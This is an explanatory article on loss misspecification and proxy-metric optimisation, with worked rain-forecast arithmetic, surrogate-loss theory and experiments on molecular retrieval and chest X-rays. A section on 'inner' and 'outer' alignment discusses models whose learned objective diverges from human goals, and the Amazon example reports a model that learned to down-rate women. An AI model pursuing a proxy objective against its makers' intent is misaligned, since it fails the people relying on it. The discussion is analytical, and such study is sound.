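# Loss misspecification and proxy-metric optimisation in machine learning

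## Losses, metrics and what a trained model is asked to predict

Loss misspecification is a mismatch between the quantity that training minimises and the result that developers want. It occurs in weather forecasting, image restoration, recommendation systems and large language models. A few lines of arithmetic can expose some mismatches, but in other cases nobody knows how to express the desired result as a number. The practice behind loss misspecification is proxy-metric optimisation, in which developers optimise a quantity they can measure because they cannot measure the one they care about.

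A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as this morning's pressure and humidity, and returns an output, such as a rainfall forecast for tomorrow. Training runs the model on many past examples and gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce one number, which is calculated by a formula called the loss function. Some branches of the field flip the sign and use a score or a reward, which training makes as large as possible. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, treats "loss function", "cost function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent terms.

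A model with a low loss on its training examples may have mostly memorised them, so developers hold some data back and judge the finished model on that. The metric they use for this evaluation can have the same formula as the loss, but often doesn't. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2022), a guide for actuaries, reserves "loss function" for learning and "scoring function" for evaluation, even when the two have the same formula.

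The goal, written as G in formulas, is what the people who train the model want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy, M, is a measurable quantity that they optimise in its place. Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Its designer wants the mug to arrive within a certain time, with nothing broken on the way. The training code contains only a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. Anything the designer forgot to include in the formula has no effect on training.

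Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before. The company wanted the tool to give strong candidates high ratings, and used resemblance to earlier hires as a proxy for strength. Rudner and Toner report that after several months the engineers discovered that the model gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The model had learned the gender disparity in Amazon's past hiring because it needed to do so to achieve a low loss. It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice.

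Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies this to models. Every candidate model has a proxy score M and a degree G to which it meets its makers' intent. M and G may well rise together across ordinary candidates. But training selects the candidates with the highest M, and the harder it selects, the more their selection depends on the part of M that is unrelated to G.

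The effect can occur without any hard-to-define human value. Fissler and colleagues imagine a thousand random forests (models that average many decision trees), identical except for the random seed used to train them. A developer scores all of them on the same held-out data and keeps the best. The winner will probably do worse on fresh data than its score suggested, because part of that score was luck. The held-out score is a fair measure of a forest's performance if it isn't used for selection, but choosing the forest with the best score makes that score too optimistic.

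### Every loss has its own best prediction

Suppose a forecaster knows that, on days like today, no rain falls 70% of the time and exactly 10 mm falls the other 30%. Nothing in the available readings separates the wet days from the dry ones. Fissler and colleagues stress that most prediction problems are like this, in that the inputs determine only how likely each outcome is. The forecaster must still decide which single number, x, is the best forecast.

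That depends entirely on the loss. Squared error charges (x − y)² when the forecast is x and the outcome is y. Its expected value on these days is

0.7 · x² + 0.3 · (10 − x)² = (x − 3)² + 21

and this is smallest at x = 3, where it equals 21. A forecast of zero costs 30 and a forecast of 10 mm costs 70. Three millimetres is the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes that are possible given the input, each weighted by its probability. It is also an amount that never falls. A forecast of zero would be exactly right on seven days out of ten, but on each of the other three it incurs a charge of 100. The forecast of 3 mm is wrong every single time, by 9 on a dry day and 49 on a wet one, and that averages out lower.

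Absolute error, |x − y|, grows in proportion to the miss. For any forecast x between 0 and 10 mm, its expected value is 0.7x + 0.3(10 − x), or 3 + 0.4x, which increases with x. The best forecast is therefore zero, with an expected error of 3 mm, compared with 4.2 mm for a forecast of 3 mm. Zero is the median of the distribution because at least half of the outcomes lie at or below it and at least half at or above it.

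Someone who fears a flood more than a false alarm will want to penalise under-forecasts more than over-forecasts. The quantile loss (also "pinball loss") does this with a level α between 0 and 1. Each millimetre of under-forecast adds α to the loss, and each millimetre of over-forecast adds 1 − α. On the rain days, the expected loss of forecasting x mm is 3α + (0.7 − α)x. If α is below 0.7, this rises with x, so the best forecast is zero. If α is above 0.7, it falls with x, so the best forecast is 10 mm. These forecasts are the α-quantiles of the distribution, where the α-quantile is the smallest value that the outcome stays at or below with probability at least α. Raising α from 0.69 to 0.71 therefore changes the best forecast from zero to 10 mm, although the weather and the forecaster's knowledge of it are the same.

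The coarsest option is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for any wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the most likely outcome, the mode.

| Loss | Expected loss of forecasting 0 mm | of 3 mm | of 10 mm | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 30 | 21 | 70 | mean (3 mm) |
| Absolute error | 3 | 4.2 | 7 | median (0 mm) |
| Quantile loss, α = 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 90% quantile (10 mm) |
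| Zero-one loss | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | mode (0 mm) |

Log loss applies to a different sort of output. Instead of an amount, the model states a probability p that it will rain, and its loss is −ln p if rain comes and −ln(1 − p) if the day stays dry. The expected loss, −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p), has its minimum at p = 0.3, where it is about 0.61. A forecaster who says 50% can expect 0.69, one who says 10% can expect 0.76, and one who rules rain out altogether faces an infinite loss on the first wet day. The best output is therefore the true probability, and where there are more than two possible outcomes it is the whole list of true probabilities. A score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities is a proper scoring rule. (The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is one for forecasts of an amount.)

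Squared error can also produce a forecast of the chance of rain if the model predicts whether it rains instead of how much. If a wet day is coded as 1 and a dry day as 0, the forecast that minimises expected squared error is the mean, 0.3, which is the chance of rain. Squared error on such yes-or-no events is called the Brier score and is a proper scoring rule. The problem with the 3 mm forecast therefore comes from using squared error to predict a single amount.

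Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, worked out the general theory. He calls a loss consistent for some summary of the distribution, such as the mean, if stating that summary gives the lowest possible expected loss whatever the distribution happens to be. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, the quantile loss for its quantile. Several losses can share a best prediction. Under mild smoothness conditions, every loss that is consistent for the mean has the form

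S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards. Taking φ(x) = x² gives back squared error. Another choice gives the Poisson deviance, a common loss for counts. A developer who is unhappy with 3 mm and swaps squared error for the Poisson deviance will get 3 mm again.

For some summaries, no suitable loss exists. Variance is a simple example. It is 0 if the outcome is certain to be 0 mm, and also if the outcome is certain to be 10 mm. If a loss made "0" the best answer in both cases, "0" would also be the best answer for a coin toss between them, because the expected loss there is the average of the two expected losses. But the variance of the coin toss is 25. Gneiting proves a similar result for conditional value-at-risk, the average of the outcomes in the worst tail, which banks widely use to measure risk. He left the question open for the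 mode of a continuous quantity, but *Metrics and scoring*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, now lists the mode as a summary with no consistent loss. Developers who want one of these quantities have to get it indirectly, for instance by predicting the full distribution first.

### The right loss depends on the goal

Loss misspecification can now be defined exactly. A loss is misspecified relative to a particular goal when the model that is best by the loss is not the model that is best by the goal. Suppose a reservoir manager wants to know how much water a hundred of these days will bring. Forecasts of the mean, 3 mm a day, add up to 300 mm, which is the right expectation. Forecasts of the median, 0 mm a day, add up to zero, and the dam may overflow. Insurers also need totals, and Fissler and colleagues choose the conditional mean for their main example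 partly because predicted means add up to the expected cost of a whole portfolio of claims. A hiker, however, wants to know whether to expect a steady drizzle that is certain to bring 3 mm or a 30% chance of a 10 mm downpour. Both have a mean of 3 mm, so a model that forecasts only the mean does not distinguish them.

The same mismatch can occur between the loss and the evaluation metric. In the rain example, a model trained on squared error has an absolute error of 4.2, while a rule that always forecasts zero has an absolute error of 3. A reader of the results table would conclude that the model had learned nothing useful.

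Gneiting ran a simulation in which three forecasters predict a volatile asset price for 100,000 days. A statistician knows the process that generates the price and forecasts the true conditional mean. An optimist forecasts 5 every day, and a pessimist forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician wins on squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The optimist wins on relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast. The ranking is a poor measure of skill here, since two of the three forecasters ignore the data. If the statistician had known the metric in advance, she could have achieved an absolute error of 0.86 by forecasting the median, or a relative error of 0.75 by forecasting something higher than the mean.

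These mismatches were not rare when he wrote. He counted 63 papers with forecast comparisons in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review*, a leading meteorology journal, and 58 of them used squared error. In three of the four business surveys he cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error, which divides the miss by the actual outcome. This metric limits the error to 100% for forecasts that are too low but has no limit for those that are too high, so a prudent forecaster will guess low. A firm that orders stock based on the sales forecast that scores best on this metric may run short, and the score won't show the problem.

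Gneiting recommends deciding in advance, either by telling the forecaster which loss will apply or by naming the summary you want and using a loss that is consistent for it. The scikit-learn documentation repeats this advice and adds that the same consistent loss should be used for training and evaluation. Its example is a network provider that promises customers no interruption longer than a minute on at least 99% of days. The target is therefore the 99% quantile of the day's longest interruption, and the loss is the quantile loss with α = 0.99. When no single summary suits every user, it helps to separate prediction from decision, as the documentation does. For example, a model can predict the probability of rain and leave each person to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

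The network provider can check its 99% promise against log files, but few goals are this easy to check. No log file records whether a candidate is strong, or whether an answer is truthful and helpful. Maier and colleagues argue that for such goals M and G are bound to differ, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases unstated, while a learning algorithm needs an explicit function. They also doubt that a coherent G exists even for one person, citing experiments in which people's choices break the standard axioms of rational preference. They argue that a match is impossible from how hard the task has proved so far and offer no proof, but their claim is hard to dispute as a description of current practice.

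### Missing the loss and minimising the wrong one

A model may disappoint because training did not get close to the lowest possible loss, or because minimising that loss was a poor goal.

The standard account of the first failure comes from Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Write L(f) for the expected loss of a model f on new cases. Four models matter:

- f\*, the best function of any kind;
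- f_F, the best function in the family that the developer has chosen, such as all neural networks of a certain design;
- f_n, the member of that family with the lowest average loss on the n training examples;
- f̃, the model that the training algorithm actually returns.

The excess loss of the finished model then splits into three gaps:

L(f̃) − L(f\*) = [L(f_F) − L(f\*)] + [L(f_n) − L(f_F)] + [L(f̃) − L(f_n)]

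The first bracket is the approximation error, the second the estimation error and the third the optimisation error. (Bottou and Bousquet average each over the random draw of training examples.)

All three errors are easy to produce in the rain example. Approximation error arises if half of all days are of the familiar kind, the other half are always dry, and the readings distinguish the two, but the model can only give the same forecast every day. Its best forecast is then 1.5 mm, and its expected squared error is 2.25 higher than that of a model that can forecast 3 mm for the familiar days and zero for the dry ones. Estimation error arises if all days are of the familiar kind but the model is trained on a record of only n of them. Minimising squared error on that record yields the record's average, which will differ somewhat from the true mean. The expected excess loss is 21/n, which is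 1 with 21 days on record and 0.01 with 2,100.

Optimisation error arises when training stops before it reaches the minimum. Suppose the record averages 4 mm, and an algorithm that began at 10 mm stops at 5 mm. The expected squared error is 22 at 4 mm and 25 at 5 mm, so stopping early adds 3 to the expected loss. Stopping early can also help. An algorithm that approached from below and stopped at 3.5 mm would have an expected loss of 21.25, lower than at the record's own average, so the optimisation error would be negative. Maier and colleagues label all three terms as nonnegative, which is not always true of this one. Fissler and colleagues arrange the terms somewhat differently and add one at the front, the inherent unpredictability, which is the loss that even f\* cannot avoid (21 for squared error on the rain days).

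Developers know how to reduce these errors, but there are trade-offs. In Bottou and Bousquet's scheme, a larger family of functions lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error and takes more computing time. More examples lower the estimation error. More careful optimisation lowers the optimisation error but takes longer. When computing time is the main limit, it can be better to optimise less carefully and process more data. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters using one random example at a time, performed best on new cases despite being among the worst of the algorithms at reaching the exact minimum. The disadvantage of a large family is also less certain than it once seemed. Fissler and colleagues describe "double descent", in which the loss on new data rises as a model grows towards the size at which it can fit every training example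 exactly, and then falls again as it grows further. Together, more data, larger models and more computation move L(f̃) towards L(f\*).

None of this changes f\*. Even with endless data and a perfect algorithm, a model trained on squared error forecasts 3 mm on the rain days. Scale can even make a model worse at its intended goal. Suppose the goal is a forecast that could come true. A model trained on a single day forecasts that day's rainfall, either 0 or 10 mm, both of which are possible, and its expected squared error is 42. A model trained on thousands of days has about half that error, just over 21, but its forecast of about 3 mm can never come true. A developer who watched only the loss would see steady progress. Weather models trained on squared error to forecast whole maps have the same problem, and they produce blurred maps.

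A low test loss is therefore good evidence that the three errors are small, but it doesn't show that the loss was the right one. Maier and colleagues state formally that the shortfall in G can be arbitrarily large even for a model whose loss is nearly optimal. They use this to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI.

The division is not sharp. More data reduce the estimation error only if they come from the situations in which people will use the model. Fissler and colleagues note that a model of Swiss motor claims from 2000 fits the claims of 2015–2020 badly because the motorways have become safer. More records from 2000 would not fix this. Similarly, an image classifier trained only on pictures of insects on leaves may learn to recognise the leaves, and fail when an insect appears on something else. Maier and colleagues suggest treating such gaps as a second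 source of misspecification, since an unrepresentative dataset in effect defines a different loss from the one the developer intended. That seems fair, though the remedy here is to change the data, not the loss formula.

### "Inner" and "outer" misalignment

AI safety researchers describe roughly this division with the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced them, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the outer alignment problem is how to align the loss function with human goals. The inner alignment problem concerns a gap between the loss function and the objective the model learns to follow.

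"Inner misalignment" has narrower and wider senses, so readers need to check which one a paper uses. For Hubinger, the inner problem arises only with models that carry out their own search or optimisation in pursuit of an objective, which he calls mesa-optimisers. By this definition, a rain model trained on too short a record is merely inaccurate. Maier and colleagues apply the term to any gap between the trained model and the best one as measured by the loss. This includes approximation, estimation and optimisation error, so they would count the rain model as misaligned.

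The term "outer" has a somewhat more stable meaning. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", pursues aims that are good for humans. This definition considers only what remains when the three errors are zero. A reader commented on the post that on any finite dataset a model can reach a perfect loss by memorising the answers, which nobody would consider aligned. The condition of infinite data excludes that case. Commenters also objected that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, in which case there is no clear optimum to inspect.

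Some researchers would drop the distinction between inner and outer alignment. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises an essay by Alex Turner, a researcher at that centre. Turner criticises a plan in which developers first capture what they want in a loss function to a very high degree, then train on it, and then get the AI to care about that objective and nothing else. He argues that each step contains an unnecessary assumption or a serious, unnecessary difficulty. On that view, a loss can be useful without faithfully stating the goal. The rain example gives this view a little support, since training on log loss produces the 30% forecast that a hiker can use, even though low log loss isn't what the hiker wants.

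## Losses that stand in for a metric or a cost

Developers train most classifiers on a loss that stands in for the result they care about. A hospital wants few wrong diagnoses, and a search engine's users want the right page at the top. Developers can measure both, but they can't train on either directly with gradient descent, because the gradients of these metrics are zero almost everywhere.

That method, gradient descent, calculates how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a model gives each day a score and forecasts rain if the score is above zero. It gives a wet day a score of −0.40. A small change to one parameter improves the score to −0.39, but the forecast is still "dry", so accuracy doesn't change. The gradient of accuracy is therefore zero almost everywhere, and at the few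 points where a forecast flips, accuracy jumps and has no gradient. Ranking metrics have the same problem, as Pu, Lian and Chen note in *Beyond Surrogates* (2026). They depend on the order of the items, and a small change in the scores usually doesn't change the order.

### Surrogate losses and consistency

The standard remedy is to replace a metric that is hard to optimise with a surrogate loss that is easy to optimise. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) gave the main theory for problems with two classes. If the outcome y is +1 for rain and −1 for a dry day, and f is the model's score, then the margin m = y·f is positive when the forecast is right. Zero-one loss, plotted against the margin, is a step at zero. A surrogate replaces the step with a slope, so raising the score from −0.40 to −0.39 on a wet day lowers the loss a little.

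Most classical surrogates are also convex. If the score is linear in the parameters, the total loss is convex too, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Minimising the zero-one loss directly is computationally intractable for many families of models. Deep networks lack the convexity guarantee because their scores are not linear in their parameters, but the surrogate still provides a gradient for training them.

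A surrogate loss is consistent with a metric if minimising the loss also optimises the metric. For accuracy, Bartlett and colleagues identify the exact condition, which they call classification calibration. It requires that, whenever the chance of rain is not exactly 50%, the lowest expected loss for a score with the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest for any score. The table applies this to days with a 30% chance of rain, where a score with the wrong sign would forecast rain.

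| Surrogate | Formula | Best score | Lowest expected loss | Lowest extra loss with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge (support vector machines) | max(0, 1 − m) | −1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | −0.40 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Exponential (AdaBoost) | e^(−m) | −0.42 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The three best scores differ, but all are negative, so all three losses give the forecast "dry", which is also the most accurate. A convex surrogate passes the test if and only if it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. Bartlett and colleagues construct one that fails because it has a kink at zero. Its best score is zero for any chance of rain between one third and two thirds, so the score's sign cannot distinguish a 40% chance of rain from a 60% chance.

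Real training stops short of the minimum, so developers also need to know what a nearly optimal surrogate loss implies. Write R(f) for the error rate of a model and R\* for the lowest error rate that any model could have, and R_φ(f) and R_φ\* for the same two quantities under the surrogate φ. The bound is

ψ(R(f) − R\*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ\*

where ψ is a function that depends on the surrogate. The last column of the table shows where it comes from. Forecasting rain on a 30% day raises the error rate from 0.3 to 0.7, an excess of 0.4. A model can't make that mistake without an excess exponential loss of at least 0.08, so an excess below 0.08 rules the mistake out on such days. Repeating the calculation for every possible chance of rain gives ψ(θ) = θ for the hinge loss, θ² for the truncated quadratic and 1 − √(1 − θ²) for the exponential loss.

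If the surrogate loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the error rate is within 1 percentage point of its own minimum under the hinge loss, 10 points under the truncated quadratic and 14 points under the exponential loss. No tighter bound of this form holds for every distribution, although Bartlett and colleagues prove tighter ones for problems in which few cases have a probability close to 50%. The hinge loss has the best guarantee of the three, but the score that minimises it is −1 whether the chance of rain is 30% or 1%. Training on it therefore doesn't require a model to preserve the probability, which a user may need later.

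### Restricted models and other metrics

Bartlett and colleagues let f be any measurable function to isolate the error that comes from the surrogate. Developers always choose from a smaller family, and sometimes a law or fairness rule restricts it further. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, study what happens when the best classifier overall lies outside the permitted set.

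For example, a forecaster serves two towns and must give both the same forecast, "rain" or "dry". Seventy per cent of her forecasts are for a town with a 30% chance of rain, and the rest are for a town with a 90% chance. "Dry" is wrong 48% of the time and "rain" is wrong 52% of the time, so she should say "dry". A model trained for this task gives each town a score, negative for "dry" and positive for "rain". The two scores can differ in size but must have the same sign. Under the truncated quadratic loss, the best pair of negative scores has an expected loss of 0.89 and the best pair of positive scores has 0.81, so training favours "rain", the less accurate answer, however much data is available. Under the hinge loss, the figures are 0.72 for "dry" and 0.76 for "rain", so training favours "dry".

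Kitagawa and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When a constraint limits only which cases the classifier may label positive, hinge losses are the only surrogates that remain consistent. When it also limits the shape of the scoring function, even the hinge loss can fail. Newer work seeks guarantees, called H-consistency bounds, for the particular family H in use. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) motivates these bounds by noting that ordinary consistency gives no information about a family smaller than the set of all functions. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) treats them as strictly stronger than ordinary consistency. These bounds still compare a model only with the best in its family, which may be poor.

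The bound also holds only for the metric it was proved for. Accuracy depends on which side of the threshold each case falls, not on the order of cases on the same side. A classifier with the best possible accuracy can therefore produce a useless ranking, as Pu and colleagues prove. However, a model that ranks cases optimally, by their true probability, can also classify them optimally with the right threshold.

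Two ranking metrics can conflict even when the same model is ideal for both. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. If two of ten search results are relevant and they rank first and last, AUC is 0.5. Moving them to third and fourth place raises AUC to 0.75, but a user who reads only the top two results now finds nothing relevant. Pu and colleagues show that the same ordering maximises both AUC and metrics that put more weight on the top of the list. However, a model with close to the best AUC may still be some way below the best possible score on the top-weighted metrics.

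### Molecular retrieval

In other problems, even the ideal output depends on the metric. De Waele, Dembczyński and colleagues (2026) analyse an example from chemistry in *On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry*. A mass spectrometer breaks up an unknown molecule and records the masses of the fragments. A model uses this spectrum to predict the molecule's fingerprint, a string of ones and zeros, each showing whether the molecule contains a certain substructure. Software then searches a database for the candidate molecule with the most similar fingerprint. Chemists usually want to identify the molecule, but many developers train the model to predict the fingerprint as accurately as possible.

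De Waele and colleagues give an example with four candidates, in which the spectrum leaves these probabilities:

| Candidate fingerprint | Probability |
|---|---|
| 11000 | 5% |
| 10100 | 25% |
| 10010 | 30% |
| 11001 | 40% |

The best answer for retrieval is 11001, the most likely molecule. The best answer for the number of correct positions is 10000, because only the first position is more likely than not to be a one. No candidate has that fingerprint, and if the software searches with it, the three less likely molecules tie for first place and the most likely one comes last. The best answer for cosine similarity, a common measure of the angle between two vectors, is 11111. A fourth metric, Tanimoto similarity, divides the number of ones that two fingerprints share by the number of positions where either has a one. Its best answer here is 11001, the same as for retrieval, though the two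 need not match in general.

As with the rain forecast of 3 mm, one output has to cover several possibilities. If the spectrum identified the molecule with certainty, the conflict would vanish. De Waele and colleagues bound the damage in terms of this uncertainty. Let p be the probability of the likeliest candidate, and let s and t be the lowest and highest similarity between any two candidates. A prediction that is optimal for similarity then loses at most

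min{ p, (1 − p)(t − s)/(1 − t) }

in the probability of retrieving the right molecule. The loss is zero when all pairs of candidates are equally similar, and can be large when some are near-duplicates and others are not.

They then trained models on two collections of spectra, MassSpecGym and the larger Enveda-180, with up to 256 candidate molecules of equal mass for each spectrum. The table gives averages over five runs of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Hit rate is the percentage of spectra for which the model ranked the right molecule first.

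| Training loss | MassSpecGym: Tanimoto similarity (%) | Hit rate (%) | Enveda-180: Tanimoto similarity (%) | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanimoto (IoU) loss | 22.1 | 9.4 | 34.4 | 43.1 |
| Cosine loss | 21.9 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 50.9 |
| Log loss on each position | 21.1 | 15.5 | 32.5 | 53.0 |
| Focal loss | 21.3 | 17.0 | 31.9 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive loss | 8.1 | 18.5 | 4.6 | 63.1 |

The contrastive loss trains the model to score the true molecule above the other candidates on its list. On MassSpecGym, it nearly doubles the hit rate of the Tanimoto loss, but its fingerprints are far less accurate. The trade-off is not strict, because focal loss, a variant of log loss that gives less weight to easy positions, beats plain log loss on both metrics on MassSpecGym. The trained models are also imperfect, so the table can't show how much of each gap would remain after perfect training, although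 the four-candidate example shows that some mismatch can remain.

A developer can also shrink the gap by changing what the model predicts. With a fingerprint called MAP4, which makes candidates easier to tell apart, the hit rate under the Tanimoto loss rose from 9.4% to 11.8%, while the rate under the contrastive loss stayed at about 18%. Other fingerprints also separated the candidates better but were harder to predict, and retrieval got worse. De Waele and colleagues recommend the contrastive loss for developers who want retrieval.

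### Writing the costs into the loss

When some errors are worse than others, many developers train on a loss that reflects the difference. A missed case of pneumonia, for example, may kill the patient, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary check. If doctors judge a miss to be 99 times as bad, the developer can multiply the loss on every pneumonia case by 99. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) reviews other methods. Developers can alter the training data, for instance by repeating the cases that are worse to misclassify, or leave training unchanged and adjust the decision threshold or the predicted probabilities afterwards.

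Costs are only one reason for weighting. The dangerous class is often rare too, and many developers worry that a model trained on a few pneumonia cases among thousands of other X-rays will miss too many of them. Weighting has also improved results on benchmark datasets.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether building the costs of errors into the training loss gives the best result as measured by those same costs. Their main experiment used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays with disease labels. They kept the 91,324 images with a single label (including "no finding") and trained a 121-layer neural network to classify them. They trained one version with log loss that weighted pneumonia 99 to 1 against every other class. They trained the other with ordinary log loss, then used a formula to apply the weights to its predictions. They scored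 both versions on test images using the weighted loss. To rule out an effect of training step size, they scaled the weights so that both versions started from the same expected loss.

The model trained without the weights had an average weighted loss of 0.749 over five runs, 7% lower than the 0.805 of the model trained on that loss. Its worst run (0.755) was better than the other model's best (0.796), and it was ahead after every pass through the training data. The researchers repeated the comparison with other diseases, with weights inversely proportional to how common each class is, and with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. For the photographs, they fine-tuned a vision transformer and gave the weight of 99 to the hardest class. "Utility" in the table is a weighted score for correct classifications, so higher is better.

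| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weighted training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
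| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average weighted loss in all seven comparisons, though for infiltration the runs overlapped. The differences in utility were smaller, and in two cases the utilities were equal to three decimal places. This is partly because a better probability changes the final classification only if it crosses a threshold.

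### Choosing and learning

The result is odd at first sight because the weighted loss is not misspecified in the sense defined earlier. Consider a simpler problem with two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia. Let q be the true chance of pneumonia given the X-ray and p the probability that the model states. The expected weighted log loss is

−99q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Setting its slope with respect to p to zero gives the best stated probability:

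p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

| True chance, q | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best stated probability, p | 9% | 50% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

Weighting the loss inflates the predicted probability p by the right amount for the decision. If a miss costs 99 and a false alarm costs 1, doctors should act whenever 99q is greater than 1 − q, where q is the true probability. This means acting whenever q is above 1%, which is exactly where p passes 50%. Anyone who knows the weights can also recover q from p. With unlimited data and perfect training, weighting the loss and changing the decision threshold would lead to the same decisions.

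Autor and colleagues explain the difference by dividing the model's task into "learning" and "choosing". Learning is finding the features of an X-ray that distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Choosing is turning what the model has learned into a stated probability. They offer this division as a way to analyse the model, which need not work in two steps. The weights are right for choosing. But gradient descent uses the same loss to adjust every parameter, including those that detect the features, and the weights change how much the loss falls when the features improve.

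Weighting pneumonia cases heavily can greatly reduce how much a better feature lowers the loss. Suppose a model can only assign a 50% chance of pneumonia to a certain group of X-rays, and a better feature would split the group into two equal halves with chances of 10% and 90%. Under ordinary log loss, the split lowers the minimum expected loss from 0.693 to 0.325, a gain of 0.368. Under 99-to-1 weighting, with the weights scaled to 1.98 and 0.02 so that they average 1, it lowers the minimum from 0.056 to 0.039. That gain of 0.017 is less than a twentieth as large. The best output is 99% before the split, and afterwards it is 92% for the low-risk half and 99.9% for the high-risk half. If all the weight is on pneumonia, the best output is 100% for every image, so using the images cannot lower the loss.

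Raising both weights together doesn't help. Developers would have to reduce the step size to match, and the curve would be just as flat relative to its height.

The flattening doesn't occur everywhere. If a feature splits a group with a 1% chance into halves with chances of 0.1% and 1.9%, the gain is 0.0050 under ordinary log loss and 0.0057 under the weighted loss. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training could be better where early learning is very easy.

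This complicates their explanation that weak incentives caused the worse result. A doctor who acts at 1% would treat a patient whose risk is 10% or 90%, so in this two-class problem the weighted loss should give little incentive to distinguish the two. Distinguishing risks just below 1% from those just above it does change the decision, and there the weighted loss gives a slightly stronger incentive. If their explanation is right, presumably the features that separate 10% from 90% also help with cases near the threshold, and a model trained on the weighted loss is slow to learn them. That is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. They also score the weighted model's outputs without recalibrating them, so some of the gap could come from miscalibrated probabilities rather than weaker learning.

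### When weighting still makes sense

The experiments cover two kinds of image task and mostly a single cost ratio. Autor and colleagues published them as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, without peer review. They reported each run's best result on the test images, which overstates the performance of both methods. This probably did not decide the outcome for pneumonia, where the better method led at every stage of training. The effect may also depend on having many classes. When three of the four authors earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question, they found a statistically significant but small difference. The working paper's analysis leaves out tasks in which a model takes a series of actions or interacts with people.

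When Autor and colleagues ignored costs altogether, leaving the unweighted model's predictions unadjusted, the model did significantly worse on the weighted measures than one trained with weights. A team that will use the raw outputs is therefore better off training with weights. The same may be true if the model outputs only a class or a hinge-type score, since the adjustment needs probabilities.

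Weighting can also help when only the last layer of a network is retrained. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses this setting and evaluates models by the error rate of their worst class. In its two-class model, weighting the rare class helps considerably if the classes are only mildly separated, but the unweighted model does better if they are far apart.

When a model gives good probabilities, adjusting the threshold after training makes it easy to change how errors are weighted, whether or not the disputed explanation is right. If the doctors later decide that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 99 times, the hospital can raise its threshold from 1% to about 4.8% and keep the same model. With weighted training, it would usually have to retrain the model.

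## Why squared error blurs weather forecasts

Under squared error, the best forecast for the rain days was 3 mm, an amount that never falls. Weather models that forecast whole maps often minimise the same loss at every point. If a storm's position is uncertain, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is an average over all the places the storm might be. That forecast shows a broad, weak disturbance, although the real storm will be compact and strong.

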